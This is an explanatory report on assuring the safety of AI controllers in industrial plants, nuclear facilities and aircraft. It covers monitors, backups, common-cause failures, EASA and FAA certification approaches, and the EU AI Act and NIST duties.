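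The backup can recover only if the switch acts early enough. Suppose a bad command can make the boiler's pressure rise by 0.1 bar per second. The monitor checks the pressure once a second, the switch takes another second, and the fuel valve needs three seconds to close. The pressure can rise by 0.5 bar in those five seconds, and stored heat adds another 0.2 bar after the fuel stops. The switch therefore has to disconnect the AI at 9.3 bar to keep the pressure from going above 10 bar. If the limit were 9.8 bar, the pressure could pass 10 bar and force the protection system to shut the boiler down.

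When the boiler is at 9.8 bar and pressure is rising fast, it is still within its safe range, but the backup can no longer keep it there. Engineers therefore have to set the monitor's limits around the smaller range of states from which the backup can recover. If the monitor also limits how far the AI can open the valve at high pressure, so that pressure rises by at most 0.02 bar per second, pressure rises only 0.1 bar during the same delays. The AI could then stay in control up to 9.7 bar.

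An aircraft may have no further protection after the switch to its backup, and the backup has to keep the aircraft flying. If the aircraft is descending at 50 metres per second and can pull up at 10 metres per second squared, it will lose 125 metres before it levels out, plus 50 metres for each second of delay. A monitor that switches only at 100 metres above the ground is therefore too late to prevent a crash.

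What the monitor measures also matters. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written by a safety consultancy for the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), distinguishes three kinds of monitor. An environment monitor checks that inputs are within the operating domain. This is easy for a temperature range but much harder for a requirement such as "adequate lighting", and software that detects unfamiliar inputs usually depends on the same training data as the model. A health monitor tracks the model's internal state, often through a confidence score, which Adelard warns against treating as a probability. A behaviour monitor checks the outputs against fixed limits. The boiler example relies on such limits, which are the easiest to assure because the monitor needs no information from inside the model.

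### How a shared weakness undermines the protection

Consider an AI controller that sends 0.5 unsafe commands a year, or one every two years. The plant's protection system fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and an accident follows whenever it fails. If the two systems fail independently, the expected number of accidents a year is

0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0005,

or one in 2,000 years. Now suppose that 1% of the unsafe commands share a cause that also disables the protection, such as a false reading from a sensor that both systems use. The protection always fails in those cases, and on the other 99% it fails as often as before:

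0.5 × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0055.

That is one accident in about 180 years, eleven times as many as there would be without common causes. Better protection would hardly help. Even if it failed on only 1 demand in 10,000, the rate would fall from about 0.0055 to about 0.0050 accidents a year. Reducing the share of common causes from 1% to 0.1% would cut the rate to 0.001.

The figure of 0.5 unsafe commands a year also needs support. IEC 61508 does not allow engineers to claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years, for a control system not built to a SIL. A model could fail much more often. If it sent an unsafe command every week, even fully independent protection would let through an accident about every 19 years. An operator therefore needs at least a cautious estimate of how often the AI will go wrong, and should count how often the protection acts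 once the AI is running.

### How nuclear regulators treat AI failure

*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), states that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. It is therefore difficult to trust one to perform a function with any level of integrity. The regulators add that testing alone cannot give significant assurance for most AI systems. Confidence may have to come from the design of the system around the component.

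The regulators sort AI uses by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. They want a robust checking process where a failure could do serious harm but people can check the output before it is used, as with a tool that helps design a safety system. If the AI acts too quickly for anyone to check, either it must work properly or more robust equipment must be able to limit the effects of its failure. AI that optimises reactor control or protection may be in this second group.

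The regulators prefer to put the simplest possible technology alongside the AI. If conventional equipment keeps the AI's outputs within a range that is safe throughout, it may remove the consequences of unexpected failures. In some uses, however, those consequences may be so serious that an operator would struggle to justify using AI at all. In others, the benefits of AI outweigh the risks. For example, a robot that handles radioactive material in a sealed glove box might damage the containment, but that risk may be negligible compared with the radiation dose it spares the workers. The paper sets no requirements, and each regulator can still make its own decisions.

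The UK regulator has since published the most detailed follow-up, Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), which grades risk partly by whether conventional monitors can detect the AI's failures. An output that is plausible but wrong may go unnoticed until it affects other equipment. Adelard recommends starting with AI that has at most limited control, such as setting one flow rate, before attempting full autonomy. Adelard considers the nuclear industry to be at an early stage of the necessary research.

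ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) describes a seven-month project in which regulators and nuclear companies worked through two proposed uses of AI before any formal application. They found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with existing regulation, though the report is not a formal regulatory position. According to ONR's summary of research it commissioned, researchers have not found suitable ways to assure safety where an AI failure would have significant consequences, but operators can use AI in many applications if they combine it with other technology. ONR now sees signs that suitable designs may allow an adequate safety demonstration in some cases.

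In the United States, the NRC reviewed its regulations and more than 500 guides, and concluded in October 2024 that they were generally sufficient for AI, though some areas might need clarification. Its current project with French and German organisations concerns software that helps regulators analyse documents such as event reports, so it adds little about the control of plants. The American and British findings are compatible, since the rules may allow AI even though operators do not yet have the evidence to use it in the most critical functions.

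### When no simple backup exists

Engineers use machine learning to recognise pedestrians because they cannot write adequate rules for the task. For the same reason, they cannot build a simple backup. Adelard argues that if a conventional system could work out the right output for every input, engineers would install it instead of the AI. The usual alternative is to hand control to a person, but people cannot always react in time. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of balancing loads on a power grid within milliseconds, which requires automatic safeguards.

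Often, though, the protection can prevent the accident without doing the model's job. A distance sensor can stop a slow vehicle for any object in its path, whether or not it is a person. Adelard's examples include limits on where an autonomous vehicle may travel and interlocks on the valves of a cooling system. Conventional software can also check some answers that it could not have found. For instance, a simulation of the plant could test an AI system's plan for a complicated sequence of actions before anyone carries it out.

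One of the two uses in the ONR project shows the limits of this approach. A model identifies particular items of nuclear waste in images, and a conventional gamma detector then measures their radioactivity. The model currently detects about 80% of the items, while the existing manual process sends no waste to the wrong place. The detector doesn't need to recognise an item to catch one that looks harmless but is highly radioactive. But it checks only the items the model has identified, so the operator still needs a way to deal with those the model misses.

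The other use is harder to protect. A model classifies X-ray images of welds as cleared or defective, and a radiographer reviews all the images with defects that need action but only a sample of the cleared ones. The target is to detect 90% of such defects with 95% confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. A system that barely met this target would miss one in ten of these defects, and no simple instrument would catch the misses. The operator has to rely on the model's measured performance and on other layers of protection, such as later inspections.

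Adelard suggests that a simpler model could act as the monitor in such cases, with a veto over the main model. Engineers can read the rules of a small decision tree, which they cannot do with a deep network. The two models may still make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data, so this safeguard is weaker than a gamma detector or a pressure switch.

### The cost of false alarms

A monitor that checks an AI controller once a minute makes about 525,600 checks a year. If it raises a false alarm on 1 check in 100,000, it will needlessly switch out the AI about five times a year. If the controller sends one unsafe command every two years, there will be about ten false alarms for every real one. If each alarm shuts down the plant, the operator loses production, and the staff may be tempted to disable the monitor.

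Shutdowns can also reduce safety. The CNSC, ONR and NRC paper gives the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. The turbine then has more unnecessary trips, which cause reactor trips and put extra demand on the reactor's safety systems. The AI has no direct role in reactor safety, but its mistakes still reduce the safety margin those systems provide.

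Operators can make false alarms less disruptive by switching to a conventional controller and shutting down only in emergencies. Staff at the ENEOS column know how to run it by hand, so losing the AI for an hour would mainly waste steam. Operators can also require two out of three sensors to agree before the monitor acts. If each sensor has a 1% chance of giving a false high reading, and the errors are independent, at least two will do so about 0.03% of the time.

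Adelard notes, however, that strict limits can remove much of the benefit of using AI, and that even a random number generator would be safe if every possible output were safe. An operator also has to show that the restricted AI does better than the conventional alternative. ONR suggests starting with stringent controls while the AI's reliability is uncertain and relaxing those that prove unnecessary. This is sensible, provided that the operator relaxes them because the evidence supports it and not because production is behind schedule.

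### Proving independence

No test can show that two systems will never fail together, because they may share a cause of failure that nobody has thought of. For example, an AI system that advises staff on which maintenance to skip can weaken protection equipment even if the two share no sensors or cables. The model may also be most likely to send unsafe commands in unusual conditions, which the designers of the protection equipment may have failed to foresee.

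IEC 61508 includes a scoring method for estimating how often duplicate hardware components will fail together, with typical results from under 1% to about 10%. The method was not designed for a trained model and the monitor that watches it. The 1% in the earlier calculation is therefore an assumption, and an operator using such a figure should test how much the result changes at 5% or 10%. At 10%, the example plant would have an accident about every 20 years.

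Engineers cannot prove complete independence, but they can remove the obvious links between the AI and the protection. They can give the protection its own sensors, power supply and computer, keep it off the AI's network, and have a different team design it. Better still, the protection can work on a different physical principle. For example, a spring-loaded relief valve on the boiler needs no computer, because it opens when the steam pressure overcomes the spring.

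Plants that add AI to an existing process often already have independent protection, designed before the model existed and sharing no software with it. They still have to check that the new controller will not create hazards or demands that the old design did not allow for. Independence is much harder to demonstrate for a product in which one supplier provides both the model and its monitor and runs them on the same computer.

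## Assuring how the model was built: the aviation approach

In functional safety, most of the evidence comes from the equipment around a model. Aviation regulators also want evidence about the model itself, especially how its developers built it. They reason that airliners became very safe partly because developers follow a stricter process for software whose failure could do more harm, and that trained models need an equivalent process.

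The accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe gives this some support. But people wrote the software behind that record line by line, so the record does not show that a similar process will work for a trained model.

### Design assurance levels

Before developing a system, engineers carry out a functional hazard assessment. They list the system's functions, work out what would happen if each one stopped or gave a wrong output, and assign a design assurance level to match the worst effect. The categories of harm in the second column are those that Green Hills Software (2025), a supplier of aircraft operating systems, lists for each level:

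| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What this means | Code that the tests must run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | Every statement and every outcome of each decision, with proof that each condition can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to cope reliably | Every statement and every outcome of each decision |
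| C | Major | Much smaller safety margins, a heavier crew workload and possible injuries | Every statement |
| D | Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | No set amount |
| E | No effect | No effect on safety | No set amount |

The last column comes from DO-178C. *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility* (2023) describes it as the primary document that the FAA, EASA and other authorities use to approve aircraft software. DO-178C sets out development and verification activities for each level. Software that moves an airliner's control surfaces usually needs level A, while a tool that suggests a cruising altitude may need only level D.

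A level determines how thoroughly developers must specify, review and test the software, on the theory that a more careful process leaves fewer mistakes. The level does not predict how often the software will fail.

### Why the usual evidence fails for neural networks

DO-178C relies on links between requirements and code, which a trained model lacks. It also relies on structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Suppose the panels that slow an aircraft after landing must rise only when its wheels are on the ground. If every test simulates an aircraft in flight, the line that raises the panels never runs. Measuring coverage exposes this gap, and the engineer has to add the missing test. Code that the tests never run may also turn out to have no requirement behind it.

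Structural coverage cannot expose such gaps in a neural network. A typical neuron computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b),

where the x values are its inputs, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The software runs the same sums whatever the input. As Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, point out, one test can therefore exercise every neuron and give 100% coverage. One photograph of a sunny runway would be enough, even if the network failed on every photograph taken in rain.

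### Learning assurance, from data to aircraft

EASA shifted the assurance effort to the data, the learning process and the checks on both, an approach that Aviation Today (2021) reported while it was still a draft. Under learning assurance, developers must show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model meets its requirements and copes with new inputs. EASA developed the idea partly through a project with the company Daedalean, and one of its worked examples is a visual landing guidance system.

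For a network that finds the runway in camera images and shows the pilot where it is, developers first describe the operating domain, such as paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on EASA's latest concept paper, explains that this description substitutes for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule that someone wrote, but they can check whether the network produced it in conditions for which they have evidence.

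Developers then specify, check and divide up the data much as they would under AMLAS. They also document the whole process, so an auditor can trace each version of the model back through its training runs to the raw images. If the network later misses wet runways, the auditor can check whether its training images included any.

Training takes place on the ground, and the model does not keep learning in flight. Developers must identify the hardware and software they used for training. To argue that the training process itself reliably produces a safe model, they must also qualify those tools, which means showing that they are dependable enough for that purpose. EASA prefers developers to rely on this argument as little as possible and to concentrate on checking the finished model.

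Those checks include tests on independent data, with small changes to the input and abnormal situations. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs than on the data its developers have seen. A simple bound for a final test with n independent examples is

true error rate ≤ test error rate + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

which holds with probability 1 − δ. If the network misses the runway in 1% of 10,000 test images, the developer can be 99% confident that the true rate is below about 2.5%. With a million images, the limit falls to about 1.15%.

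The formula is valid only if the test images are a random sample of what the aircraft will meet. Frames from the same landing are not independent, so 10,000 frames from 20 landings do not count as 10,000 tests, and a sample without fog cannot be used to bound the error rate in fog. Bounds calculated from the training data also require a measure of the model's complexity, and for large networks they are often too loose to be useful.

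When developers adapt the model to the aircraft's computer, they must document each change and show that it has not made the model worse. If they later change the computer, they must work out which parts of the assurance to repeat, because the earlier approval does not automatically carry over.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with design running down the left side and testing up the right. For machine learning, EASA adds another V, which makes a W. The learning V runs from requirements down through data and training, then up to verification of the trained model. The implementation V runs down from that model to the software and hardware on the aircraft, then up to tests of the installed version against the original requirements. Developers must verify the trained model at the middle peak of the W, before they install it, so they can tell whether a later error came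 from training or from installation.

The committee writing aviation's joint standard drew on AMLAS and UL 4600. In aviation, though, the design assurance level also determines how much of the work a developer must do. The method's weakness is its lack of detail. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that EASA sets objectives but has no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. EASA has managed a research project, MLEAP, to find practical methods for some of the hardest objectives, including generalisation and robustness.

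### Proposed Issue 03 and the two highest levels

EASA publishes non-binding guidance for applicants in concept papers. Issue 02, from March 2024, covered only machine learning systems that assist people or work with them. EASA (2026) released proposed Issue 03 in June for a consultation that closed on 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons from explicit knowledge) and advanced automation, in which the user may be remote or absent.

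According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the new paper also covers large language models and cautiously allows off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical their use may be. EASA still does not consider general AI that could do any job certifiable. The paper accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of a learned system, and aims to bound the uncertainty instead.

EASA initially excluded machine-learning components at levels A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute this to limited operational experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. The amount of testing required also makes level C a sensible limit. For large aircraft, the usual target for a major failure is no more than one per 100,000 flight hours. An engineer relying on testing alone would need about 300,000 hours without a failure to be 95% confident of meeting that target. The target for a hazardous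 failure is a hundred times stricter and would require about 30 million hours, or 3,400 years.

The exclusion probably still stands. Neither EASA's June announcement nor its September summary of its AI work for Asia-Pacific regulators (EASA, 2026) mentions lifting it. But Issue 03 could narrow it. It proposes that a system shown to make operations safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower, unless a failure would be catastrophic. If the final wording applies the exclusion after that reduction, a function that now needs level B could drop to level C and become eligible.

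### The state of the rules

Binding European rules are coming in two parts. EASA published the general part, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act. It proposes detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. The public comment period closed in March 2026. On 10 September, Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that EASA had not yet published its responses.

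The other part will apply the general specifications to individual fields such as aircraft design and air traffic management. Bailey, in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation*, gave 2026 as the date for this second proposal, but it had not appeared when Ryan wrote. The terms of reference, EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list 17 regulations and regulatory frameworks to amend, from airworthiness to the licensing of air traffic controllers. The terms also base the work on Issue 02, so the rules could lag behind the newer concept paper on matters such as reinforcement learning.

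Until the rules arrive, EASA can set conditions for individual projects, using the concept papers as a guide. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that several companies had already applied and that the first formal approvals were due by the end of 2025. EASA's September summary does not mention any approvals.

Industry's own standard is late too. Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write the standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. A first ballot on the draft in 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. That August, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft and now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

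The first edition will apply only to models that developers train on labelled examples and then freeze, and only up to level C. It leaves out information security and human factors. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in mid-2027.

### The FAA's route and the cruise-level adviser

The FAA began later and chose to learn from individual projects. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing processes unless they are clearly inadequate, and to start with uses where a failure would do little harm. It separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which adapts in operation, and limits the first approvals to learned AI. When a project raises a question that existing rules do not answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an Issue Paper.

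The best-documented case is Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests the best altitude to a pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. The function only advises the pilot, who makes the decision, so it has level D. Collins deliberately chose a modest function. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins as saying that the function was not a new capability and that the goal was "to test the certification path itself".

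Collins gave the FAA a white paper with evidence on the network's design and operating domain, the training data and how engineers had collected and used it, and test results for accuracy and reliability. Collins and the FAA worked together directly for more than a year and agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness rules. The FAA approved an Issue Paper recording the method, which applies to several FAA equipment standards. The network still had to meet the normal requirements, even though it was a small part of a larger system.

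This is progress, because a company and a regulator agreed on what counts as adequate evidence for a neural network in a cockpit. But bad altitude advice mostly wastes fuel, and the older algorithm can supply a correct answer for any test case. A network that looks for obstacles on a runway has no such reference to check against, and its mistakes could kill people. The published accounts describe the agreed method but give no error rates or results from service. One of them comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

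### Where the two regulators agree and differ

Bezzecchi and colleagues find that EASA and the FAA agree on the technical problem. Both accept that existing standards are not enough by themselves, both want to start with frozen models in less critical uses, and both take part in the work on the joint standard. Their differences concern how to proceed and which evidence matters most:

| | EASA | FAA |
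|---|---|---|
| Starting point | General objectives before approvals | Individual projects before general rules |
| Tool for early cases | Special conditions and project reviews | Issue Papers |
| Main emphasis | Learning assurance across the whole development process | Measured properties of the deployed model |
| Concern about the joint standard | It may arrive too late for the EU rules | It gives too much weight to process |

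The FAA has described six properties that it wants applicants to turn into requirements and support with evidence. They are the model's precision on cases with known answers, its behaviour inside and outside its operating domain, its expected error in use, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and the completeness of its data.

An aircraft maker that sells in both the US and the EU may have to produce both sets of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who all work for aerospace manufacturers, warn that duplicate certification could make the technology too expensive to use. They recommend that the regulators adopt the joint standard, run pilot projects together and recognise each other's findings under an existing US–EU agreement. Until then, they advise building components that can meet whichever regulator's requirement is stricter.

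### Does a good process give a good model?

The FAA's complaint about the joint standard points to a basic weakness of the approach, which is that a team can document its data, follow every step of the W-shaped process and still produce a model that fails on wet runways. Decades of service suggest that a careful process usually produces good conventional software. Machine learning has no comparable record, so nobody knows whether level C work on a model provides as much safety as level C work on ordinary code.

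Learning assurance includes tests of behaviour, and EASA's preference for evidence about the finished model brings its position closer to the FAA's. The process also provides information that tests cannot. If every image in the final test comes from a dry runway, a good score will not show whether the model works on wet ones. A proper review of the data should reveal this gap, provided the reviewer thinks of wet runways.

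Some American companies make the opposite objection. The Aerospace Industries Association's *Policy Principles for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Within Aviation* argues that regulators should judge the whole system rather than the model, and that AI should not face higher safety requirements than conventional technology with the same risk. Equal safety is a reasonable demand, but a manufacturer cannot show it with the old evidence if one test gives full coverage of a network, so equal treatment still requires new kinds of evidence.

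FAA-sponsored researchers are testing an alternative that depends less on a prescribed process. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), the developer argues that a product has three "overarching properties", which are in effect the fixed top claims of a safety case. The specification must capture what people need from the product (intent), the product must meet that specification in foreseeable conditions (correctness), and anything else it does must cause no unacceptable harm (innocuity).

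The researchers applied it to a hypothetical level A system that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown. Cameras on the nose and wings feed neural networks, which estimate how far the aircraft is from the centre line and which way it is pointing. Paul and colleagues call the results promising but say the method needs more work. Their report is not FAA policy. Another FAA report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

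### Frozen, narrow models and general ones

Aviation's method works best for a model that does one job in conditions its developers can describe. The aircraft maker Joby follows this pattern closely. Evans reports that Joby engineer Jean-Guillaume Durand told the panel only three functions in the company's autonomy software use machine learning: navigation without GPS, obstacle detection and terrain awareness. The rest of the software uses classical methods.

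Freezing the model makes it possible to verify a fixed product, but it slows improvement because each new version needs at least an analysis of which evidence still holds. Durand thinks periodic updates could eventually improve safety without full recertification, but says regulators and industry have not yet defined how.

A general language model is a much poorer fit. Its users can ask it almost anything, so its operating domain is hard to describe. The company that installs it usually has no access to the training data, which rules out most of the data checks, and the supplier may replace the model within months. Under an EASA proposal, some tools that approved organisations use in their own work may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies their output. An engineer could then use a language model to draft a maintenance document if a competent person checks all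 of it. The proposal does not help with a model that acts before anyone can check its output.

The same limits affect industrial plants that want to borrow the method. The ENEOS column controller does one narrow job, but it was trained by reinforcement learning, so the first edition of the joint standard would not cover it. Cost is another obstacle, because an aircraft manufacturer can spread it over hundreds of identical aircraft, while a model for one distillation column or water plant may have only one user. Plant operators could still adopt the cheaper parts, such as keeping an independent test set, recording where the training data came from, and repeating the tests on the computer that will run the plant.

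## Assigning duties to organisations: law, guidance and developers' own policies

Technical safety methods differ by sector and keep changing. Learning assurance suits aircraft makers and relief valves suit boilers, but neither helps much with a language model that schedules maintenance crews. Supporters of organisational duties therefore argue that a general framework should specify who must manage the risk, keep the records and answer for a failure, and let engineers in each sector choose the methods.

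The case for assigning duties to organisations is strongest where several companies share one system. Suppose a heating company buys a model to run its boiler. One firm trained the model without seeing the boiler, another built it into the control system, and the heating company's staff operate it without having seen the training data. In the second winter the boiler burns a different fuel and the model starts to drift. Unless someone has a duty to watch for drift, each company can reasonably assume that another is doing it. Testing the model before installation would not reveal that nobody had this duty.

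### Which infrastructure AI the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses of AI, including safety components that help run electricity, gas, heating and water supplies, road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. AI that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product law requires assessment by an outside body.

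These lists leave out some critical operations. Chemical production is not in Annex III, so a European copy of the ENEOS distillation controller would be high-risk only if one of the product laws covered it.

Much depends on what counts as a safety component. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines it as a component that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. A component fulfils a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce such risks. AI used only to optimise performance, automate work or add convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

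If the boiler supplies a heating network, a model that watches for dangerous pressure is a safety component because of its purpose. A model that adjusts the fuel valve to save gas is meant to optimise, so it counts only if its failure would endanger someone. The supplier could argue that its failure would endanger no one, since the independent protection cuts off the fuel at 10 bar whatever the model does. An inspector could reply that the protection sometimes fails, and that the model's mistakes determine how often the plant needs that protection. The amended definition does not settle whether to judge the model with or without the protection. TR 5469 places the fuel-valve model at Level C, where the engineer must justify the choice of technology.

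An AI system can be classed as high-risk even when a person stays in charge. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's draft guidelines base this classification only on the system's intended purpose, so AI that merely advises an operator can be high-risk. One of the Commission's examples is a system that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres.

A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs a narrow procedural task. The provider must then register the system, document its assessment and show it to the authorities if they ask.

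### What the provider must do

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks for as long as the system is in use. The provider first identifies the known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimates how serious they are in normal use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. It revises this analysis when monitoring after the sale reveals new information.

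The Act also sets an order for dealing with those risks. The provider must first remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for what remains and give users the information and training they need. For the boiler, the provider could add a second pressure sensor, limit how far the model can open the fuel valve, and warn operators that the training data included no days colder than −15°C. The provider must test the system against metrics and thresholds that it chose in advance. It must also judge the remaining risk acceptable, though the Act gives no figure for this.

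A quality management system covers the whole company. The provider needs written procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reporting, and must state which managers and staff are responsible for each. The provider should use risk management to show that the boiler model is safe enough, and the quality system to show that it will work as carefully on its next model. The 2026 amendments let smaller companies scale down their quality systems, as long as the level of protection stays the same.

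The provider must also meet requirements on training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It must keep the documentation for ten years. Deployers have fewer duties, mainly to follow the instructions, oversee the system and monitor it.

### Who checks the provider's work

Providers of infrastructure systems in Annex III assess their own compliance. They confirm that their quality system meets the Act, examine their technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and apply the CE mark. Notified bodies, the outside organisations that governments authorise to assess products, currently have a role in Annex III only for biometric systems such as face recognition.

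Products under Annex I follow the assessment procedure in their own product law, which may involve a notified body. That procedure also takes priority if a system falls under both annexes. An outside assessor may therefore examine a safety model in a pressurised boiler, while the supplier of a model that protects an electricity network can approve the model itself. The difference depends on how EU law classifies the equipment and very little on how many people a failure could harm.

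Self-assessment gives the provider a lot of control. The provider states the system's intended purpose, which helps determine whether the system is high-risk. It then decides how much risk is acceptable and confirms that it has met its own duties. A provider under pressure to sell has a reason to make each of these judgements in its own favour.

Supporters can reply that authorities may demand the documentation later, and that breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Industrial plants have also long carried out their own hazard analyses under inspectors' oversight. This reply is fair where inspectors exist and understand the technology, but the European Union cited delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. Until those authorities are working well, an operator that wants independent scrutiny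 should write it into the purchase contract.

Providers also lack a clear benchmark. A company that follows a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is legally presumed to comply with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, but were still developing the rest, including those for accuracy and robustness.

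The gap could hurt product manufacturers most. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. A manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards, or Commission specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for the AI.

### How the Act reaches aircraft

Very little of the Act applies directly to aircraft, because civil aviation is in Section B of Annex I, which lists fields that have their own detailed approval systems. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it must take into account the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The 2026 amendments extend this duty to more parts of the EU's aviation law.

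EASA has proposed specifications for AI in response to the AI Act. An aircraft maker will deal with EASA under aviation rules and will not need a separate AI Act assessment. Manufacturers will not have to prove the same thing twice, and people who understand aircraft will decide what a requirement such as "robustness" means for a landing system. But the instruction to "take into account" the AI Act's requirements is loose, so the protection depends on what EASA and the Commission finally write.

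The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B as well, but gave the Commission firmer instructions. It must add requirements to the machinery rules that reflect the Act's provisions on high-risk systems, including quality management and incident reporting, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

### The dates now in force

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

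| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI under the product laws in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. If a supplier sells one unit of a controller model before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

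Industrial equipment often stays in service for decades, so this exemption could matter long after 2027. It also gives suppliers a reason to launch products before the deadline. The amendments do not specify whether retraining a model counts as a significant change of design. A heating company that retrains its boiler model every spring could be running a very different system by 2030 under the same product name and on the same hardware.

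Some critics, such as Raposo (2026) in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, think the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". On this view, they give the EU more time but don't fix the law. The extra months could still be useful if the missing standards arrive, but two deadlines for those standards have already passed.

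### When an operator becomes the provider

Under EU law, an operator can take on the provider's duties without developing a model. If a water company licenses a general language model and connects it to the alarms that warn of contaminated water, the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the model a high-risk purpose. It must then produce the risk analysis and technical documentation for a model it did not train.

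Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must give the water company enough technical documentation to assess compliance, describe known limitations and ways the system fails, and allow access for testing. These duties don't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A general-purpose AI company could therefore avoid them by including such a prohibition in its terms of use.

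The provider of a high-risk system must also have a written agreement with whoever supplies its AI models and components, specifying the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. This gives the water company a legal basis for requesting this information and access, although a large supplier can decline the business. Operators should therefore settle access to test results and failure reports before they buy, and treat a refusal as a reason to choose a different model.

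### NIST's four functions

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's high-risk rules for infrastructure AI. Its best-known general framework is NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from 2023, which organises the work under four functions:

| Function | What the organisation does | Example for the boiler |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | Sets policies, assigns responsibilities and decides how much risk to accept | Directors name a manager who answers for the model |
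| Map | Describes the intended use, who could be affected and what could go wrong | Engineers list the hazards of letting a model move the fuel valve |
| Measure | Tests the system and tracks the risks | Staff count how often the protection system acts |
| Manage | Decides which risks to treat first and whether to go ahead | The manager limits the valve's movement or cancels the project |

The Govern function applies across the other three, because mapping and measuring achieve little if nobody has the power to act on the results. The work is also meant to be repeated. For example, if staff find that the protection activates twice a month instead of twice a year, the engineers have to return to their list of hazards and the manager has to reconsider the project.

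The NIST framework does not set an acceptable level of risk. One heating company could decide to tolerate an accident every 2,000 years and another every 200, and both could follow all four functions. This flexibility lets a hospital, a bank and a power company use the same framework. But a customer learns little from a supplier's statement that it "follows the NIST framework" unless the supplier also discloses its risk limits and test results.

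NIST is developing a version of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for critical infrastructure. Its April 2026 announcement, *AI RMF Profile on Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, invites operators and suppliers to join a mailing list and working discussions. The profile is meant to point operators to specific practices and help them tell suppliers what they need. Sheh and Stanley's concept note says the profile will cover old equipment, sites spread over large areas, and systems that must fail safely or lose performance gradually. The note gives no publication date.

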